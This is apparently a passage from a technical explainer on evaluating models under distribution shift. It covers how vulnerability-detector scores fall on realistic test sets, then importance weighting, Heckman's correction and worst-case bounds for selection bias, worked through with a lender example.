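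They had also replaced synthetic code with real code and removed many duplicates, so selection was only part of the change. In three of the older collections, between 62% and 69% of the examples were duplicates once the detectors' software had processed them, so a model could score well by memorizing its training data. Prevalence was not the whole problem either, because the four detectors also did poorly on the earlier collection of real code, in which 45% of the functions were vulnerable. After retraining, their F1 scores on it were between 35 and 57, below the 62 that flagging every function would have scored.

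Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) went further and tested detectors on entire projects in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*. They built their dataset, Real-Vul, from the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in an older dataset, BigVul. They sorted the vulnerable functions by the date they were fixed, using the earliest 80% for training and the latest 1,110 for testing. For negatives, they took all the other functions, 913,249 in total, from a version of each project dated after its last fix. They left out any function identical to a vulnerable one, because older collection methods could label the same function vulnerable in one place and not vulnerable in another.

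About one function in 800 in this test is vulnerable. Some of the negatives may contain vulnerabilities that nobody has reported, so a few of the apparent false alarms may be correct. The team ran four detectors on their original tests and on Real-Vul:

| Detector | Precision, original test | Precision, Real-Vul | Recall, original test | Recall, Real-Vul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 87% | 1% | 98% | 87% |
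| LineVul | 96% | 1% | 84% | 90% |
| ReVeal | 29% | 10% | 59% | 80% |
| IVDetect | 39% | 2% | 63% | 84% |

LineVul found about 1,000 of the 1,110 vulnerable functions but raised 114,629 false alarms. The study also reports that AUC fell for every detector, to 0.58 for LineVul, but 0.58 is inconsistent with those counts. A detector that flags 90% of vulnerable functions and about 12% of the rest must have an AUC of at least 0.78, because if one function of each kind is picked at random, the detector will flag only the vulnerable one about 78% of the time.

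Real-Vul changed the ratio of vulnerable to other functions, the negatives and the dates at once, and DeepWukong was also trained on new data because its original training data were synthetic. Training on Real-Vul did not solve the problem. With the natural ratio, LineVul and DeepWukong flagged almost nothing, so they had 99% accuracy and 0% recall. After training on equal numbers of vulnerable and other functions, LineVul had a precision of 11% on Real-Vul and 84% on its original test. The same model produced both figures, so the difference comes from the tests.

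In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) tested detectors on vulnerabilities disclosed after the period covered by the detectors' training data. Their test, VentiVul, covers 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium disclosed from May 2025 onwards. Its 13,326 functions are 263 vulnerable ones, the repaired version of each, and the other functions in the same files. They trained LineVul and ReVeal on each of four older collections, and none of the eight detectors had an F1 above 8.7. One version of LineVul flagged almost every function, so it caught all the vulnerabilities, but its precision was 2%, the share of functions in the test that are vulnerable.

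They also counted how often a detector flagged the vulnerable version of a function but not the repaired one. The trained detectors did this for at most 5.3% of the pairs, and four open-weight language models, used without further training, did it for at most 5.8%. Tossing a coin for each version would get 25% of the pairs right. The detectors did worse because they usually gave the same answer for both versions.

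These language models all date from before May 2025 and are far behind current ones. They were also given each function without the code that calls it, and some functions are dangerous only because of how other code uses them. So the result is weak evidence about what a current model can do with access to a whole project.

### How much of the fall is due to the ratio

The rule for precision roughly estimates how much precision each detector would have lost if only the prevalence had changed. The table compares that estimate with the precision the researchers measured.

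| Detector and new test | Original precision | Expected if only the ratio changed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker on ReVeal data | 87% | about 60% | 11% |
| SySeVR on ReVeal data | 83% | about 75% | 9% |
| LineVul on Real-Vul | 96% | about 30% | 1% |
| LineVul on VentiVul | 97% | about 90% | 4% |

The estimates use the share of vulnerable functions in each whole collection. The share in the exact test files may differ, but the gaps are too wide for that difference to explain them. The ratio matters most for Real-Vul, where vulnerable functions are rarest. In the other three rows, it accounts for less than half of the fall.

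The rest has several possible causes, which these studies did not separate. Lu and Lagaisse say that their comparisons between collections cannot isolate any one factor, because size, labelling, projects and ratio all vary together. Label errors are one possible cause. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites an earlier study that found between 20% and 71% of the labels in such collections were inaccurate. The PrimeVul paper attributes the fall in a model's F1, from 68.3 on BigVul to 3.1 on PrimeVul, to a combination of poor labels, duplicates and unrealistic evaluation.

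Scores also depend on whether a model gets credit for finding part of a vulnerability. In *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection*, Sejfia, Das and colleagues (2024) found that 53% of the vulnerabilities in DeepWukong's data spanned more than one of the pieces of code that it classifies separately. Scores generally fell when they gave credit only for finding a whole vulnerability. Even with the original scoring, DeepWukong's accuracy dropped from above 90% on its own data to 56% on ReVeal's.

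### Whether a balanced test is a fair way to compare models

Developers who use balanced tests can reply that they want to know which model is better, not how many false alarms each will raise. Balanced tests also need far fewer labels. At 1% prevalence, a team would have to label about 50,000 random cases to find 500 positive ones, while a balanced test with 500 positive cases needs only 1,000 labels.

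The reply is correct if the negatives are a random sample of the real ones and the comparison uses AUC, because the ratio of positives to negatives then doesn't affect how the models rank. With accuracy or F1, the ranking can reverse. Suppose detector A has 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, while detector B has 75% and 99%. On a balanced test, A is more accurate (90% versus 87%). At 1% prevalence, A's precision is 6% and B's is 43%, so most users would prefer B.

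Evidence from vulnerability detection is mixed on whether the choice of test cases changes which model scores best. In the 2020 study, Devign and SySeVR outperformed the other two retrained detectors whether 9% or 45% of the functions were vulnerable. But Devign's best published score was the lowest of the four, since each team had reported results on its own data. In Lu and Lagaisse's study, LineVul trained on BigVul had an F1 of 91.0 on BigVul's own test set, compared with 23.6 for ReVeal. On VentiVul, ReVeal scored slightly higher, 8.7 to 6.9, though its score covers only the functions that its software could process.

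ReVeal's apparent lead over the other models on Real-Vul, with a precision of 10%, is probably an artefact of a test with too much vulnerable code. Its reported accuracy of 89% and recall of 80% are compatible with that precision only if about 1.5% of the code in its test was vulnerable, twelve times the share in Real-Vul as a whole. With the share in Real-Vul, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1%, like LineVul's. DeepWukong and LineVul were far ahead of ReVeal on their original tests, but not on Real-Vul.

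Changing the negatives can change how models rank, even when they are compared by AUC. Bian and colleagues tested a simple model that only counts the words and symbols in a function. On the ordinary PrimeVul test, its AUC was 0.848, higher than those of CodeBERT and three similar language models, which ranged from 0.826 to 0.837. Against negatives of similar length, its AUC fell to 0.647, below all four. They also designed a detector to ignore length, which scored the vulnerable version of a function higher than the repaired one in 59.4% of pairs, compared with 41.9% for CodeBERT. But the detector's AUC on the ordinary test was 0.806, lower than that of ranking functions by length.

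Some newer tests are balanced and use the hardest negatives, the repaired versions of the vulnerable functions. Detectors can't benefit from easy negatives on these tests, but the tests may not separate good models from poor ones. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reports that leading models were within four to six points of small open ones on two such tests, and that every model scored between 49% and 54% on a third. Models often give the same answer for both versions of a function, and their F1 score then depends mainly on which answer they give. On a balanced set, flagging every function gives an F1 of 67 and flagging none gives 0, although accuracy is 50% in both cases.

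Many recent systems are also harder to compare because they choose which code to inspect. *Reva* (2026) avoids this by running its detector and several agents on the same held-out PrimeVul functions. The detector matched or beat agents built on the same language model, with fewer false alarms. Testing on whole projects is closer to actual use. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that agents built on older open models such as Llama 3.1 did badly in such tests, often flagging harmless code in Python projects.

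*Antaeus* (2026) used stronger models to search whole projects for 35 known vulnerabilities. Its system found 20 of them with Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4, while the best competing method found 13. It also raised more false alarms than the competing agents, but it examined every candidate function, while the agents examined only those they selected. Ranking the two approaches by false alarms therefore also requires knowing how many non-vulnerable functions each one examined.

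## Reweighting the labelled cases

A lender has no outcomes for rejected applicants, so it cannot test a model on them, but it still has their application forms. If it chose borrowers using only the information on those forms, it can see which kinds of applicant are underrepresented among its borrowers and give more weight to the few it has when it scores a model.

Suppose half of all applicants are in group A and half in group B, and the lender approves 90% of A and 10% of B. Its model correctly predicts repayment for 90% of applicants in A and 60% in B, and these rates are the same for approved and rejected applicants. Its accuracy on all applicants is therefore 75%. But 90% of approved applicants come from A, so testing the model only on them gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87%.

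The importance weight of a labelled case with inputs x is

w(x) = P(s=1) / P(s=1 | x)

This is the share of all cases that the filter selects, divided by the share it selects among cases with inputs x. The lender approves half of its applicants overall, so the weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 for a borrower from A and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for a borrower from B. Multiplying each part of the restricted score by its weight gives the accuracy on all applicants:

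0.9 × 0.556 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75

The lender needed only to know how many rejected applicants belonged to each group, not whether any of them would have repaid.

### Why the weighted score is correct

Let ℓ(x, y) be the model's loss on a case with inputs x and label y, for example 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average weighted loss among the selected cases is a sum over all combinations of x and y:

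Σ P(x, y | s=1) × w(x) × ℓ(x, y)

By Bayes' rule, P(x, y | s=1) = P(s=1 | x, y) × P(x, y) / P(s=1). If selection depends only on the recorded inputs, P(s=1 | x, y) is the same as P(s=1 | x). Substituting this and the definition of the weight gives

Σ [P(s=1 | x) × P(x, y) / P(s=1)] × [P(s=1) / P(s=1 | x)] × ℓ(x, y) = Σ P(x, y) × ℓ(x, y)

The selection probabilities cancel, leaving the average loss over the target population. Zadrozny proved this for any classifier and any loss, so the same weights correct an error rate, a squared error or a financial loss.

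She checked the result on records of charity donors, whose average donation was $15.62. She selected people from the four lower income levels with probability 0.3 and people from the four higher ones with probability 0.9, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. Richer people gave more, so the plain average of the selected donations was consistently too high. The weighted averages centred on $15.62.

The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that selection depends only on the recorded features, which is why y drops out of the selection probability. If the lender's staff also used an unrecorded impression of who was reliable, the few people they approved from group B would be unusually good risks, and the weights would count each of them five times.

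The second assumption is overlap, meaning that P(s=1 | x) is above zero for every kind of case in the target population. If the lender rejected everyone in group B, it would have no borrowers from B, and the weighted score would be group A's 90%. Overlap is easier to check than selection on features, because the application forms show which kinds of applicant never became borrowers.

Several samples can together provide the overlap that none provides alone. In *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, Laforgue and Clémençon (2019) studied samples that each cover only part of a population, as when one clinic tests only patients over 50 and another only patients under 60. Patients in their fifties appear in both samples, so an analyst can use them to work out how much weight to give each sample. Under certain conditions, a model trained on the combined samples approaches the best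 achievable error at the same rate as if there had been no selection. The method requires the analyst to know how each sample was selected, and Laforgue and Clémençon stress that no method can offer guarantees without some understanding of the selection process.

### What large weights cost

Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 borrowers, 900 from A and 100 from B. After weighting, the 100 people from B determine half of the score. The effective sample size is a standard measure of how much precision this costs:

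(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25) = 360

The 1,000 labelled cases therefore carry about as much information as 360 cases drawn at random from all applicants. This estimate assumes that the loss varies equally in both groups, but here it varies more in group B, where the model is right 60% of the time, than in group A, where it is right 90% of the time. The standard error of the weighted score is 2.5 percentage points, the same as 300 random cases would give. With 1,000 random cases, it would be 1.4 points.

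In Zadrozny's charity example, the weights were only 2 and 0.67, so the effective sample size was three-quarters of the real one, and she reported only a slight increase in variance. Stronger selection reduces the effective sample size much more. If the lender approved only 1% of group B, there would still be overlap, but about 11 of its 1,000 borrowers would come from B, each with a weight of about 45, and the effective sample size would be about 43. Liu and Ziebart (2014) note in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* that reweighting has large estimation errors when selection is strong and labelled cases are limited.

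Some of this loss of precision may be avoidable. Suppose A and B are two loan officers rather than groups of people, and the lender assigns applicants to them at random. One officer approves 90% and the other 10%, and the model is right about 75% of each officer's applicants. The unweighted score is then correct and has the precision of all 1,000 borrowers. Weighting by officer gives the same answer on average, but with the precision of about 360 borrowers.

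Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about training in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*. A change in an input that is irrelevant to the label still changes the weights, and can make the weighted loss more variable even when the weights are exactly right. This qualifies Zadrozny's advice to record every variable that affected selection. A developer can leave a variable out of the weights if, once the other inputs are known, it affects neither the label nor the model's prediction. If the developer is unsure, including the variable protects against bias but makes the score less precise.

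Developers can also accept some bias in return for precision by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the lender's weights become 0.745 and 2.24, and the effective sample size rises from 360 to 800, but the score becomes 82.5%, still 7.5 points too high. Kimura and Hino describe another version, which replaces w with w / (1 − λ + λw) so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. Both methods are most useful in training, where a more stable model may perform better even if the case weights are slightly wrong. In a test, they leave part of the bias in the reported score.

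### Where the weights come from

The idea came to machine learning from statistics. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, had survey samples and designed experiments in mind. He weighted each observation by how common its inputs were in the whole population relative to the sample, P(x) / P(x | s=1). By the rule for conditional probability, this ratio equals P(s=1) / P(s=1 | x). The weight can therefore be estimated either from the two distributions of x or from only the chance of being selected.

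Zadrozny used the second form. A lender has the forms of all applicants and knows which of them it approved, so it can train a classifier to predict s from x and use the predicted probability as P(s=1 | x). The classifier never needs to know who repaid. If the unlabelled cases are a separate random sample of the target population instead, the classifier learns to tell the two samples apart. Where d(x) is the predicted probability that a case comes from the labelled sample, the weight is

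w(x) = (1 − d(x)) / d(x) × (number of labelled cases / number of unlabelled cases)

With 1,000 borrowers and a random sample of 1,000 applicants, 100 of the borrowers and 500 of the applicants would come from group B, so its weight would be 500 / 100 = 5, as before. It would be a bad sign if a classifier separated the two samples perfectly, because that would mean they did not overlap.

Small errors in the estimated selection probability change the score most where selection is rare. Suppose the lender's classifier estimates the approval rate in group B as 5% instead of 10%. The weight for B doubles to 10, and after rescaling so that the weights average 1, the score falls from 75% to 70%. The same five-point error in group A, an estimate of 85% instead of 90%, would change the score by less than half a point.

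In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2006), Huang, Smola and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem by finding the weights without estimating any probabilities. Their method, kernel mean matching, chooses weights that give the labelled cases the same average features as the unlabelled ones. If the only input is age, weights that match the average age may still get the spread of ages wrong. Adding age squared as a feature would correct the spread, and further features would correct finer details. A kernel is a function that compares two cases as if it had computed a very long list of such features for each. With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, only the correct weights match all the averages.

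With limited data, the match is only approximate, and it gets worse as the largest weight, B, grows. In the bound that Huang and colleagues proved, m labelled cases count as only m/B². For the lender this would be 1,000 / 25 = 40, much lower than 360 because the bound allows for every weight being as large as B. In their 23 experiments with deliberately biased training sets, kernel mean matching always did better than no weighting, and in 13 it was the most accurate of the three methods they compared.

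### What errors in the weights do to a model

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, asked how much worse a model becomes when developers train it with estimated weights instead of the true ones. The simplest estimate involves sorting the cases into kinds and counting. If 50 of 500 similar applicants were approved, the estimated selection probability is 0.1. Let n be the number of cases, labelled and unlabelled together, m′ the number of distinct kinds among the labelled ones, and p₀ the share of the rarest kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated selection probability is within this distance of the true one:

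√[(ln 2m′ + ln 1/δ) / (p₀n)]

The product p₀n is roughly the number of cases of the rarest kind. If the lender has 10,000 applicants of two equally common kinds and wants 95% confidence, p₀n is 5,000 and the distance is 0.03. If it divides the same applicants into 100 kinds, the rarest of which has ten applicants, the distance is 0.91, which guarantees almost nothing about a probability.

Cortes and colleagues then showed how these errors carry over to the model. For a family of methods that includes kernel ridge regression and support vector machines, the error of the model trained with estimated weights differs from that of the model trained with true weights by at most

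(a constant) × B² / λ × √[(ln 2m′ + ln 1/δ) / (p₀n)]

Here B is the largest value of 1 / P(s=1 | x), true or estimated, and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model simple. Halving the smallest selection probability can therefore quadruple the bound. Collecting more unlabelled cases, which are often cheap, reduces the bound. Stronger regularisation also reduces it, because each case then affects the model less, but too much makes the model worse.

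They also compared methods on nine regression datasets, using a decision tree to sort the cases into clusters. The score was the squared error divided by the variance of the outcome, so lower is better. Cluster weights beat no weights on all nine datasets, while kernel mean matching beat no weights on five and did worse on the other four. On a dataset of house prices, the score was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with the true weights, 0.375 with cluster weights and 0.595 with kernel mean matching.

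These results conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who always found an improvement. One likely reason is that kernel mean matching has settings that developers must choose, and Cortes and colleagues knew of no principled way to tune them. Their experiments also favour weighting of any kind, because for each dataset they tried ten patterns of selection and reported the one in which the true weights helped most.

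Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, build uncertainty about the selection probabilities into training. They use the distance that Cortes and colleagues derived as a margin around each estimated probability, then train the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable probabilities within those margins.

All these methods work poorly when cases have many inputs, because few cases are then alike. Jiao and colleagues first train a network to summarise the inputs in a few numbers that are enough to predict the label, then weight by the summary. They bound the model's excess error, which is how far its error is above the lowest possible. With p inputs and n cases, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−β/(2β+p)), where β measures how smoothly the label depends on the inputs. With a summary of d numbers, d replaces p. If β is 2, a thousandfold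 increase in data reduces the bound by about 12% with 100 inputs and by about 78% with a summary of five numbers. The result for the summary assumes that it retains everything relevant to the label, which a trained network may not achieve.

### Choosing between models

Developers use cross-validation to choose a model's settings as well as to report its score, and scores from selected cases alone can favour the wrong settings. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiplied the loss on each held-out case by its importance weight before averaging. By the same cancellation as before, the leave-one-out version gives, on average, the error in the target population of a model trained on n − 1 cases. This holds for any loss, model and training method, provided the weights are correct.

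They used weighted cross-validation to choose λ, the power that flattens the weights. In a simulation, they fitted a straight line to a curve, with training cases mostly in one region and test cases in another. The average squared error over 1,000 runs was 0.069 with the best λ, 0.077 with the λ chosen by weighted cross-validation, and 0.356 with the λ chosen by ordinary cross-validation. In a second simulation with two classes, the error rates were 9.0% with the best λ, 10.8% with weighted cross-validation, and 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation.

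The gains on real data were smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish two intended movements, using 14 recordings of brain signals from five people. The signals change between the training session and a later one, so the researchers estimated the weights using unlabelled signals from the first half of the later session. The weighted method made fewer errors than the unweighted one on five recordings, more on one and the same number on eight. The largest improvement reduced the error rate from 22.5% to 17.5%. The weighted method also did better on three recordings than choosing λ by ordinary cross-validation, and worse on none.

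Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge that a score that is right on average can still lead to a poor choice if it varies a lot. Estimated weights can also leave the score biased. Kimura and Hino cite 2016 experiments by Kouw and Loog in which several estimates of the weighted error were consistently too low.

### When training needs no correction

Selection on features did not change Zadrozny's logistic regression, and it need not harm any model that can represent the relation of label to input exactly. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a university course, argues this from the log-loss, which penalises a model for assigning a low probability to what happened. For any input, the expected log-loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. A model that predicts the true probabilities for every input therefore has the lowest average loss whatever the mix of inputs, so changing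 the mix by weighting does not change which model is best.

According to Shimodaira's abstract, the best weights depend on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true relation. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best with enough data, and unequal ones only waste information. If it is misspecified, the best weight for a case is the ratio of its density in the population to its density in the sample. With a moderate number of cases, the best choice lies between the two.

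An example that Huang and colleagues took from Shimodaira's paper shows why a misspecified model needs weights. The true relation is the curve y = −x + x³, and the model is a straight line. When the model is used, the inputs cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the best line falls by 0.73 for each unit of x. The training inputs cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best line rises by 0.5 for each unit. An unweighted fit would therefore slope upward, although y mostly decreases with x where the model is used. A cubic model would recover the true relation from either set of inputs.

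Real models are rarely specified exactly, and this matters more for some than for others. Zadrozny trained four kinds of classifier on census data after making people under 30 nine times as likely to be selected. With logistic regression, the harm from selection shrank as the training set grew. With naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated within each class, the error rose as she added more biased data. With a support vector machine, more data did not remove the harm. A decision tree did well, although she had expected selection to affect it.

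Zadrozny argued that even a perfectly specified model needs correction in testing. Suppose that 90% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, and that group membership is all the lender knows. A model that gives exactly these probabilities cannot be improved. If it predicts the likelier outcome for each person, it predicts repayment for everyone and is right about 90% of A and 60% of B. As in the lender example, its restricted score is therefore 87% and its true accuracy is 75%. Testing the model only on borrowers overstates its accuracy by 12 points, even though training it only on them did not make it worse.

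Cortes and colleagues, by contrast, write that the correction "is only needed for the training sample". They assume that the test cases come from the target population, as those in their experiments did. A lender that has labels only for its borrowers has no such test cases.

### Weights in large neural networks

Weights often have little lasting effect on the training of large neural networks. Kimura and Hino describe 2019 experiments by Byrd and Lipton, who found that weights changed a network's decisions early in training but that the effect faded as training went on. Networks trained with different weights ended up with similar solutions, whether they were simple image networks or transformers, the type of network behind current language models. This is probably because a large network can fit every training case almost perfectly. Once the loss on a case is close to zero, multiplying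 it by five makes little difference.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the other two. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, to separate common from rare digits by step 150, and to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it was learning all the distinctions at a similar pace by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model of the learning process, training with and without weights ended with the same result.

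The practical advice is therefore to stop training early or use regularisation, so that the network does not fit every case perfectly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that one common form of regularisation restored part of the effect of weighting on images. Its three experiments on covariate shift found little difference in accuracy between methods, though it suggests that the data may have been unsuitable. Zhao and Thrampoulidis weighted by class, not by the probability of selection, so their result supports the advice for selection bias only by analogy.

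Kimura and Hino also describe dynamic importance weighting, which estimates the weights from the features the network is learning and alternates between updating the weights and updating the network. In 2024, they wrote that the behaviour of importance weighting in large language models was not yet understood. They noted that earlier attempts to use weights to adapt language-processing systems to new kinds of text had sometimes given poor results, perhaps because of how often different words occur.

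Developers can still weight a test score. A network that fits all its training cases still makes mistakes on held-out ones, and weighting those mistakes changes their average in the way the proof describes, however large the network is. A weighted test is also part of the remedy for training, because developers who stop training early use a held-out score to decide when. If that score reflects only the selected cases, they may stop at the wrong time.

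## Modelling the selection and bounding the unknown

The weights gave the lender the right answer only because it chose borrowers solely from their application forms. Few real selections work that way, because loan officers and doctors also act on impressions they do not record. The people being selected act on private knowledge too. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of an applicant who turns down a loan after getting an offer from a rival bank. They add that selection often results from a chain of choices by different people, so a bank that understands its own decisions may still not understand its customers' decisions.

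Suppose the lender's officers are good judges of character when they deal with group B. As before, each group makes up half of the applicants, and the lender approves 90% of A and 10% of B. The model predicts that everyone will repay, which is true of 90% of A and 60% of B. Of every 1,000 applicants in B, 600 would repay and 400 would not. The officers approve 80 of the 600 and 20 of the 400, so the model is right about 80% of the approved applicants in B. In group A, the officers' impressions make no difference.

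- Restricted test: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89
- After reweighting: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85
- True accuracy: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

Reweighting removes only 4 of the 14 points of error. In B, the officers approved 13.3% of applicants who would repay and 5% of those who would not, so the weights should be 3.75 and 10 instead of 5 for both. The lender could calculate the correct weights only if it knew how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

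The lender could not detect the mistake from its records. If the officers had no insight, and 800 of every 1,000 applicants in B would repay, the lender would have the same forms and see the same 80 repayments and 20 defaults. No calculation on those records can distinguish the two situations, however many applicants there are. An analyst must either add an assumption about how the selection works or report a range of possible answers.

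### Heckman's correction

Heckman's 1979 method adds an assumption and uses two equations. It is for linear regression, where the outcome is an amount, such as the lender's profit on a loan.

The selection equation gives each applicant a score, z = γ·x_s + u, and the lender approves the loan if z is above zero. The term x_s stands for the recorded facts that affect approval, γ for their weights, and the error u for everything unrecorded that affects it, such as the officer's impression. Heckman assumed that u follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

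The outcome equation is y = β·x + v, where y is profit and x is the recorded facts that affect it. The error v covers everything unrecorded that affects profit, and is also normal, with standard deviation σ.

The two errors have correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, whatever impressed the officer is unrelated to profit, and selection is on features. If ρ is positive, officers tend to be impressed by applicants who turn out to be profitable, so approved applicants have a higher average v than applicants in general.

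The model shows how much higher. Write c for γ·x_s, the recorded part of an applicant's score. The lender approves the applicant only if u is greater than −c, and the average of u above that point is

λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c)

where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c and Φ(c) is the area under it to the left of c, which is also the chance of approval. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. Since v rises by ρσ on average when u rises by 1,

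average profit on approved applicants = β·x + ρσ × λ(c)

The last term is the correction, which is small when approval is almost certain and large when it is rare. λ is 0.195 for group A, where the chance of approval is 90%, and 1.755 for group B, where it is 10%. If σ is £200 and ρ is 0.5, the lender earns about £20 more per loan on approved members of A than it would on all of A, and about £176 more on approved members of B than it would on all of B.

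The analyst first fits the selection equation to all applicants, which requires only their forms and the lender's decisions, and calculates λ for each borrower. The analyst then regresses profit on x and λ, using only the borrowers. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β without selection bias. The expected profit from any applicant, approved or not, is then β·x.

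### Why the method needs a variable that affects only selection

Suppose the lender records only each applicant's group. It can observe the average profit on approved members of A and on approved members of B. These two averages cannot determine the three unknowns it needs, which are the average profit each of the two whole groups would bring and ρσ.

A variable that affects approval but not profit solves this. Suppose the lender assigns applicants at random to a strict officer, who approves 10% of B, or a lenient one, who approves 50%. Then λ is 1.755 for the strict officer and 0.798 for the lenient one. If the average profit on loans to members of B is £275.50 for the strict officer and £179.80 for the lenient one, the gap of £95.70 must come from the difference of 0.957 in λ. So ρσ is 95.70 / 0.957 = £100, and the average profit from all of group B would be 275.50 − 1.755 × 100 = £100.

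With many recorded inputs, the analyst can run the method without such a variable, because λ follows a curve while β·x is a straight line. The regression can then separate the two only by that curvature. Over much of its range λ is nearly straight, so it almost duplicates the other inputs and the estimates become unstable. The curve's exact shape also depends on the assumption that the errors are normal. If they are not, or if the true relationship between profit and income is curved, the analyst may mistake one kind of curvature for the other.

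Assigning officers at random makes the assumption of a normal distribution less important, but the lender still relies on it to estimate the profit from applicants whom neither officer would approve. If one officer approved everyone, the lender would not need the assumption.

### Extending the correction to classifiers

Adding λ to a classifier does not work in the same way, because the average error among selected cases is no longer a multiple of λ when the outcome is yes or no. *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with William Greene's method, which fits both equations together. Its example is a model that predicts first-year students' performance from their school grades and test scores, when the university has no results for students who have not chosen a major.

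Greene's method puts a random error ε inside a logistic regression and lets the same ε influence selection. For any given value of ε, selection and outcome are independent, so the probability of a labelled case is the probability of its label times the probability of its selection. The probability of an unlabelled case is the probability that it was not selected. Because ε is unobserved, the method averages these probabilities over many random draws of ε, then searches for the values of β, γ, σ and ρ that make the whole set of records most likely.

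Mai and colleagues object that unlabelled cases do not directly affect the fit of β, because their probability does not depend on it. Their method, BiasCorr, uses one classifier, trained on the labelled cases, to predict a label for each unlabelled case, and another to estimate the case's chance of selection. They prove that the resulting loss is less biased than Greene's, depending on the share of missing labels.

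The filled-in labels are a weak point, because they come from a classifier that was trained only on selected cases. In the lender example, 80% of borrowers in B repaid, so such a classifier would predict that all the rejected members of B would repay, although 42% of them would default.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski took the other route in 1989 and asked what the data show without any assumption about selection. The accuracy on all cases is a weighted average, and the lender knows everything in it except the accuracy on the rejected half, which must lie between 0 and 1:

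- Lowest possible accuracy: 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.445
- Highest possible accuracy: 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.945

The true accuracy of 0.75 is inside this range, but so are the misleading figures of 0.85 and 0.89. The range is always as wide as the share of cases without labels, which here is 50 percentage points. Testing on more borrowers estimates the ends of the range more precisely but does not narrow it.

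The range for group A is 0.81 to 0.91, and for group B it is 0.08 to 0.98. Averaging the two gives the same overall range as before, 0.445 to 0.945, so knowing the groups does not narrow it. It does show that almost all the uncertainty is about B.

The same method works for any score with a minimum and a maximum. Log-loss has no maximum, so without further assumptions it has no worst case. Rates such as sensitivity are harder to bound, because the missing labels affect both the number of positive cases and the number the model found. Rambachan and colleagues bound such rates by solving an optimisation problem.

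### Narrowing the bounds

Between assuming that selection depends only on recorded features and assuming nothing, there is a lot of middle ground. Rambachan and colleagues describe it with a single quantity, δ(x). Among people with the same recorded inputs x, it is the rate of the outcome in the unselected group minus the rate in the selected group. For the whole population,

rate among everyone = rate among the selected + share unselected × δ(x)

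If δ(x) is zero, selection depends only on the features. If δ(x) can take any possible value, the result is the worst-case range. The analyst chooses limits for δ(x) between these extremes, and the method turns them into limits on a model's risk predictions and performance.

The simplest way to set the limits is to assume that the rate among unselected people is at most some multiple, Γ, of the rate among similar selected people. Suppose the lender assumes that rejected applicants are at least as likely to default as approved ones in the same group, and at most Γ times as likely. The possible accuracy of its model is then:

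| Assumption about rejected applicants | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same default rate (Γ = 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Up to 1.5 times the rate | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Up to 2 times the rate | 0.755 | 0.85 |
| Up to 2.5 times the rate | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Up to 3 times the rate | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| No assumption | 0.445 | 0.945 |

These ranges are much narrower than the worst-case range, but the true accuracy of 0.75 lies outside the first three. Rejected members of B default 2.1 times as often as approved ones, so an analyst who assumed a ratio of at most 2 would report a range that excludes the true accuracy. The analyst cannot tell from the data which value of Γ is large enough.

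Other information can set the limits with less guesswork. The lender may know whether rejected applicants defaulted on something else, such as a credit card. Suppose that the card and loan outcomes differed for 15% of its borrowers in B, and that the same would be true of the rejected applicants. If 40% of the rejected applicants defaulted on a card, between 25% and 55% of them would have defaulted on the loan. The model's accuracy on B would then be between 0.485 and 0.755, instead of between 0.08 and 0.98. These limits assume that card and loan outcomes differ equally often in both groups, which the lender cannot check.

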